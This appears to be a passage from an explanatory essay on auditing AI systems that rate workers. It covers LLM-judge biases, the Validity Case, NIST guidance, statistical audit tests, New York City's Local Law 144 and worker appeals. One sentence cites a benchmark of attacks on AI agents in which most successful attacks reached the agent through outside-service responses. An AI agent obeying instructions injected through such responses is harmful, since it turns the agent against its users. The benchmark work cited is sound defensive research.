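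*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied 50 open models on comparisons in which the better-looking answer was the worse one. The models' verdicts agreed with people 45.6% of the time, while a simple classifier reading their internal activity reached 84.6%. The classifier's score fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, so looking inside the model helps less than the first score suggests. Still, a judge can hold information that its verdict doesn't reflect, and training may only need to teach it to use that information.

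Finding a signal in a judge's internal activity does not show that the judge used it, and the same limit applies to Yu and colleagues' probes. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that reading this activity gave no advantage when the judge scored one answer at a time against a set of criteria, which is closer to how an employer would rate a worker.

### Applying this to people

*AgenTracer*, *Aegis* and the replay methods deal only with AI agents, and the studies of evidence-first judging, named biases and reward models tested judges on texts. None trained or tested an evaluator on a person's work. Their results show that a model can get better at finding a planted mistake in a log or ignoring a confident tone, but not that it would be fairer to the complaints worker. Her file contains far less about what she did than an agent's log does.

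An employer can't get labels by rerunning a worker's quarter or planting mistakes in her work, but it does know the cause in some cases, such as the week when the database was down and everyone's results fell. An evaluator that attributes a worker's bad week to carelessness when the outage caused it has failed an easy test. If the supervisor assigns complaints at random for a month, the company can also compare groups of workers fairly and check the evaluator's average verdicts against the results. This would show whether the evaluator is systematically harsh on people with difficult caseloads, although it couldn't confirm the verdict on any one of them.

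## Auditing an evaluator and handling challenges

A builder can tune an evaluator, knowingly or not, to pass the builder's own tests, so someone else should check it before anyone relies on it. Suppose the complaints department's employer wants to warn every worker rated below 35 out of 100, because it takes a low rating as a sign of too little effort. It hires an auditor to check whether the evidence supports this plan.

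The auditor starts by finding out what managers take the rating to mean. If the manual describes the rating as a forecast of closed cases but managers treat it as a measure of effort, the auditor has to test whether it measures effort, because the warnings depend on that claim.

### The Validity Case

The company then has to set out its evidence. Mukundan and colleagues propose using a Validity Case, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that affects people. A Validity Case answers seven questions. The table applies them to the planned warnings.

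| Question | What the company would have to show |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | What "too little effort" means, and which workers, period and decisions the claim covers |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | Why closed cases measure effort, and whose results are missing |
| What could undermine the inference? | Which other causes it considered, such as harder cases, and how far each could change the result |
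| Why does the evidence apply here? | That the tests covered this department, this version of the software and the managers who use it |
| What reliance is justified? | That warning low-rated workers does more good than harm, compared with the alternatives |
| Who must answer a challenge? | Who is responsible at the software firm and at the employer, and who can overturn a warning |
| When must reliance change? | Which changes call for new tests, and who can suspend the rating |

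The software firm supplies evidence of what its product can do and where it fails, while the employer has to justify using it in this department. An assessor then judges whether the evidence supports the planned use. Mukundan and colleagues want the assessor to set the standard of evidence before testing, where feasible. They reject any universal accuracy threshold, because the right standard depends on how serious the errors are, who suffers them and whether anyone can reverse them. They also warn against averaging the answers into one risk score, because an excellent forecast of closed cases would then make up for having no evidence about effort.

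The assessor can reach four findings:

- The claim has no defensible meaning. The institution must reword or withdraw it before relying on it. "Overall worker quality" would probably fail in this way, since nobody could say what would count as evidence for it.
- The claim makes sense, but the evidence is too weak. The institution must find better evidence, narrow the use or hold off, and it can't count the uncertainty against the worker.
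- The evidence supports a limited use. The institution may use the evaluator for that purpose only, with restrictions it can enforce and continued monitoring.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption turns out to be false. The institution must suspend the use, find out how far the problem extends and reconsider past decisions.

If the company has never recorded how difficult its cases are, its evidence about effort is too weak. It can keep forecasting closed cases while it starts to record difficulty. If its records show that low-rated workers do as well as colleagues with similar cases, the evidence contradicts the claim about effort, and the company needs to review its past warnings. An assessor can also allow a controlled trial, in which the company calculates ratings for a quarter and compares them with a careful reading of the workers' files, without issuing any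 warnings.

Nobody has yet tried the Validity Case. Mukundan and colleagues would want a trial to test whether assessors reach consistent findings, whether people get effective remedies, and whether decisions improve on those made under existing checks. Consistency would be the cheapest to test, by having several assessors review one company's file separately. If half approved the warnings and half suspended them, the procedure would not yet be reliable enough to affect anyone's job.

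### NIST's guidance

NIST makes some similar recommendations in MEASURE 2.5, the part of its voluntary playbook about showing that a system is valid and reliable. It advises developers to document how they test construct, internal and external validity, and the assumptions behind any stand-in measure. It also advises them to report how much their results vary, for example with confidence intervals or by bootstrapping (repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data).

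NIST's guidance is most useful on what to do when someone uses a system outside the conditions in which its developers validated it. Suppose the developers validated the rating software only for staff with at least six months in the department, and a manager opens the rating of someone in her second month. Under NIST's suggestions, the software would alert him that the rating is outside its valid range, request a human review, and log the input data and the system's settings. An auditor could later use the log to count how often managers relied on such ratings despite the alert.

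MEASURE 2.5 is a checklist for developers, and its suggested actions do not include a remedy for a worker whose rating is unsupported. The Validity Case provides one, so a company could use NIST's checklist to produce the evidence and the Validity Case to decide how to act on it.

### Testing what changes the verdict

The auditor mainly tests the evaluator by changing one thing and checking whether the verdict changes. Before running the tests, the auditor should write down which results would count as a failure, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

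Matched-pair tests use the same two kinds of pairs as training, but with cases the evaluator has never seen. One kind varies luck and the other varies conduct. In a luck pair, it counts as a wrongful change if only the worker whose customer refused the offer falls below the warning line.

Language models can also give different answers to the same file, so the auditor should submit some files twice. If 2% of those repeats cross the warning line, this variation alone would produce about six changes in 300 pairs. The company would then have to make the evaluator more stable, perhaps by averaging several runs, before anyone could measure its response to luck.

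To test whether the evaluator can find the correct explanation, an auditor can plant a cause in copies of real files. For example, the auditor can add a database outage and lower everyone's results on those days, or add signs that a worker was careless. Evaluators sometimes recognise edited records, so the auditor should also include some natural cases, such as a real outage.

The mix of test cases can produce a false pattern. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a benchmark of attacks on AI agents and found that 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an outside service. But 84.6% of the test tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the first figure is not evidence that such responses are a special weakness. An auditor who finds that most wrongful blame involves angry customers should likewise check what share of all the test cases involve angry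 customers.

The negative control described earlier compares how satisfied each worker's customers were before they complained. To see how much workers would differ by chance, the auditor can shuffle the workers' names among the cases 1,000 times and measure the spread between workers each time. If the real spread is larger than in 990 of the shuffles, the supervisor is probably giving some workers unhappier customers, and the company has to show that the rating allows for this.

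Sensitivity analysis shows how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain a gap in performance, and an auditor can sometimes then look for such a cause. Suppose a worker's resolution rate is 12 percentage points lower than that of colleagues with the same mix of easy and hard cases. By the omitted-variable formula, an unrecorded problem that lowers the chance of success by 30 points would explain the whole gap if it were 40 points more common in her cases than in theirs (0.3 × 40 = 12).

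One possible explanation is that she had more customers who had already rejected an offer from someone else. If the auditor reads 50 of her files and 50 of her colleagues', and finds such customers in 30 of hers and 10 of theirs, the difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22 to 58. If the 30-point effect is right, these customers lowered her result by 7 to 17 points, which is at least half of the gap and possibly all of it, so a warning would be hard to defend.

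Finally, the auditor compares the evaluator's stated reasons with what actually changes its score. The auditor can repeat the label-swapping test of Marioriyad and colleagues using last quarter's rating or a supervisor's remark. They reported the net shift, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out, so an auditor should count every change instead. If a remark moves 20 workers above the warning line and 20 below it, the net shift is zero although 40 people got a different result.

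The auditor can also start from the reason the evaluator gives. If the evaluator cites slow replies, the auditor replaces the worker's reply times with the department's average and runs the file again. If the score stays at 31, slow replies probably did not determine it. But two facts may each be enough to keep a score low, so that changing only one has no effect. The auditor should therefore also test changing the cited facts together.

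A clean audit result means little if the tests could not have found a fault. To check this, an auditor can run all the tests on a second evaluator deliberately built to penalize bad luck. If that evaluator also passes, the tests are too weak. This method adapts a similar check that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend for reruns of agents.

### What 300 clean pairs prove

Suppose the auditor draws 300 files at random from the department's cases, makes a luck pair from each, and finds no wrongful change. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent pairs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

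(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%. An evaluator that wrongly changed its verdict in 1% of such pairs would have only a 5% chance of getting through the test without an error. A handy approximation for a test with no errors is 3 divided by the number of pairs, so getting the bound down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs. A few errors raise the bound quickly:

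| Wrongful changes in 300 pairs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

A 1% rate may be tolerable for planning but not for warnings. In a firm that reviews 20,000 workers a year, up to 200 of them could receive a worse verdict each year because of chance.

The bound holds only for cases like those in the test, not for another department or for the software after its next update. If only 40 of the 300 pairs involved customers who threatened to sue, the bound for that kind of case is about 7%. If the auditor wrote 30 stories and made ten versions of each by changing names and dates, all ten versions of a story may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test contains only 30 independent cases, and the bound is about 9.5%.

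It also covers only one kind of error, so the auditor has to report results for the pairs that vary conduct as well. If the evaluator detected the difference in conduct in 240 of 300 such pairs, its detection rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

### Who should audit, and with what access

Mukundan and colleagues call for an independent assessor when the consequences are severe, when people dispute the assumptions, or when the institution's incentives make its own review hard to trust. Warnings that can lead to dismissal meet at least the first condition. They also say reviewers need knowledge of the field, access to the evidence and enough resources to examine it. The complaints department would therefore need a statistician working with someone who has handled complaints, because a statistician alone may not know that a customer's second complaint is harder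 to settle than the first.

The auditor needs to run altered files through the same version of the evaluator that the company uses. The tests also require records that the evaluator may not use, such as who assigned each case and why. To see how the rating affects people, the auditor needs the managers' instructions, the reasons printed on warnings, and a log of when managers overrode the rating and how challenges ended.

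Outsiders can do some of this without the company's cooperation. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* tests whether hiring software that infers personality from résumés or social media profiles produces stable scores. Unstable scores are enough to cast doubt on the software, but showing that it measures personality takes more than stability, and an outsider usually can't see what happened to the applicants.

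Companies sometimes offer to disclose their code or the weight of each factor instead, but this can't settle which of two explanations is right when both fit the same records. If the employer revealed that the rating is 40% closed cases, 30% speed and 30% customer marks, the complaints worker could check the arithmetic, and an auditor could confirm that the formula leaves out her sex. Neither would learn whether closing few cases shows a lack of effort, because that depends on how the supervisor shares out the work, which isn't in the code. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about a hiring model, where knowing the features shows what lowered an applicant's score but not whether those features indicate poor integrity.

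Testing the software alone isn't enough either. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model's help. The models did well when tested alone, but the people using them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group using their usual resources. An auditor should therefore watch managers use the rating on sample files. If managers warn workers whom the software marks as "cause unclear", those workers gain no protection from the software's abstaining.

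### New York City's audit law

New York City requires audits of some evaluators. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that make hiring or promotion decisions or substantially assist with them. An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

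The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not require a minimum ratio.

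For tools that give scores, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. This can miss what matters to applicants. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio between the two rates is a perfect 1, even if everyone in the top 5% is a man and the employer interviews only the top 5%.

None of these figures shows whether a score measures what the employer says it does, or why anyone received a low one. If the complaints department used its rating for promotions, it could publish an audit with equal results for every group and still rank the worker with the hardest cases near the bottom. The law also does not cover other kinds of discrimination. According to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), advocates who asked about disability were told it would be too hard to measure.

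Missing data can hide a problem even in what the audits do measure. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84, and rejects another 20 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the rate for women would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio would be 0.70. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data in published audits, they found that the tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8.

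Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and, by early November 2024, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although, according to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

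The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its process. When an employer has posted no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it has violated the law or falls outside it, which is the problem *Null Compliance* is named for.

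Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The fine for each violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing a low ratio could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. DCWP had not followed its own written procedure for reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

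Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

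The department has since gained money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, describes a new research and analytics division and lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. These changes may lead to better reviews of the audits employers publish, but they would do less about employers that publish nothing unless the department also starts looking for them.

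### When a worker challenges her rating

Unlike an audit, which checks the evaluator in general, a challenge checks one verdict. In a good procedure, the complaints worker receives an explanation before the warning takes effect. The legal rights to an explanation described earlier would give some people part of this. She also needs to know what the company is claiming about her, which records and colleagues it compared her with, what other causes it considered, and who can change the result. She can't learn any of this from "Your rating was 31", but she would know what to dispute if the company wrote, "You closed fewer cases than colleagues, and we did not adjust for difficulty."

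New evidence can change different parts of the decision:

- The record. If the software credited her with a colleague's cases, the company corrects the file and runs the evaluator again.
- The comparison. If she shows that most of her cases came to her after someone else had failed to settle them, the company has to find colleagues with similar work or admit that there are none.
- The explanation. If she shows that a case she failed to settle was hard, that failure becomes almost no evidence of carelessness, as in the earlier Bayes calculation.
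- The action. If the evidence shows that she lacks training, the company may still have reason to act, but a warning is probably the wrong response.

A person who challenges a score doesn't have to supply a better one. Mukundan and colleagues discuss a job applicant who explains a career break, and note that the explanation doesn't establish a new probability that the applicant will stay. It may show that the original comparison was unsuitable. If it does, the institution has to explain whether its claim still applies.

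The company should carry the burden of proof, since a worker can't disprove a claim about her diligence and the company holds most of the records. The company can reasonably ask her for a specific objection, such as "my cases were harder", so that it knows what to check. If it still can't tell whether her effort or her caseload caused the low rating, it should withdraw the warning. Some careless workers will escape warnings this way, as employers may object, but the company can reduce their number by recording how difficult each case is, which the worker can't do.

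The reviewer must be able to overrule the rating, because rerunning the software on the same accurate records would only produce the same answer. If the company uses a language model to help with reviews, it should at first withhold the original verdict from the model, since an earlier verdict can sway it.

An AI agent's operator or developer can supply new evidence by rerunning the agent with the suspected cause of failure fixed. If the agent succeeds much more often than in unchanged reruns, the AI judge's owner should withdraw the verdict and remove it from any training data.

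A successful challenge often exposes a fault that also affected other people. Mukundan and colleagues want the institution to reconsider similar cases, and their possible remedies include a fresh assessment, correction of inferred records and notice to anyone who received them. Suppose the worker's challenge shows that the software ignores whether a colleague had already failed to resolve a case. The company searches two years of records and finds 400 warnings, 60 of them to workers who mostly handled such cases. It should reassess all 60, whether or not those workers complained. It also has to tell any manager who used the old rating to refuse a promotion, because correcting the file would not by itself reverse that decision.

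The company should search for every worker affected by the fault. If it looked only for workers with the same job title who had objected to the same warning, it would miss a colleague who lost a bonus because of the same fault and never asked why.

### How audits and appeals fail

A company can complete every part of a Validity Case without testing anything. It might answer "What could undermine the inference?" by writing that managers consider difficulty where appropriate. Only testing matched pairs or examining real decisions would show whether this is true. The comptroller's review in New York shows how much a superficial check can miss, since both sets of reviewers had the same published audits. An assessor should therefore reject any answer that cites no test, record or defended assumption.

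Auditors can also choose what to test. Gerchick and colleagues report that researchers worry auditors will select the data or models that give the most flattering figures. An auditor who is paid by the company and hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to do so. Registering the test plan with a regulator or a workers' representative beforehand would make this harder, as would letting someone other than the company draw the sample of files.

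Audit results may become outdated or disappear. An audit of one version of a model is weak evidence about the next, so a change in the model, the workforce or the way cases are assigned should trigger new tests. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. A public archive would let people see whether a tool had improved or the auditor had only changed the method.

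An appeals process most often fails unnoticed, because a worker who is new, afraid of her manager or unable to understand the notice may never challenge a bad rating. Mukundan and colleagues warn that an appeals process becomes another barrier to fair treatment if only unusually well-resourced applicants can use it. A company can make appealing easier by accepting spoken objections, finding the relevant records itself and letting a union or colleague help.

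Even then, a low number of appeals is poor evidence that the ratings are sound. New York's hotline would have produced few complaints however many employers broke the law. A company can get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of warnings that nobody challenged. Suppose it issued 1,000 warnings last year, and three workers appealed successfully. If a careful review of 100 random warnings finds that 12 lacked adequate support, then probably around 120 of the 1,000 did, and almost certainly more than 60. The company should then reassess many workers who never appealed.
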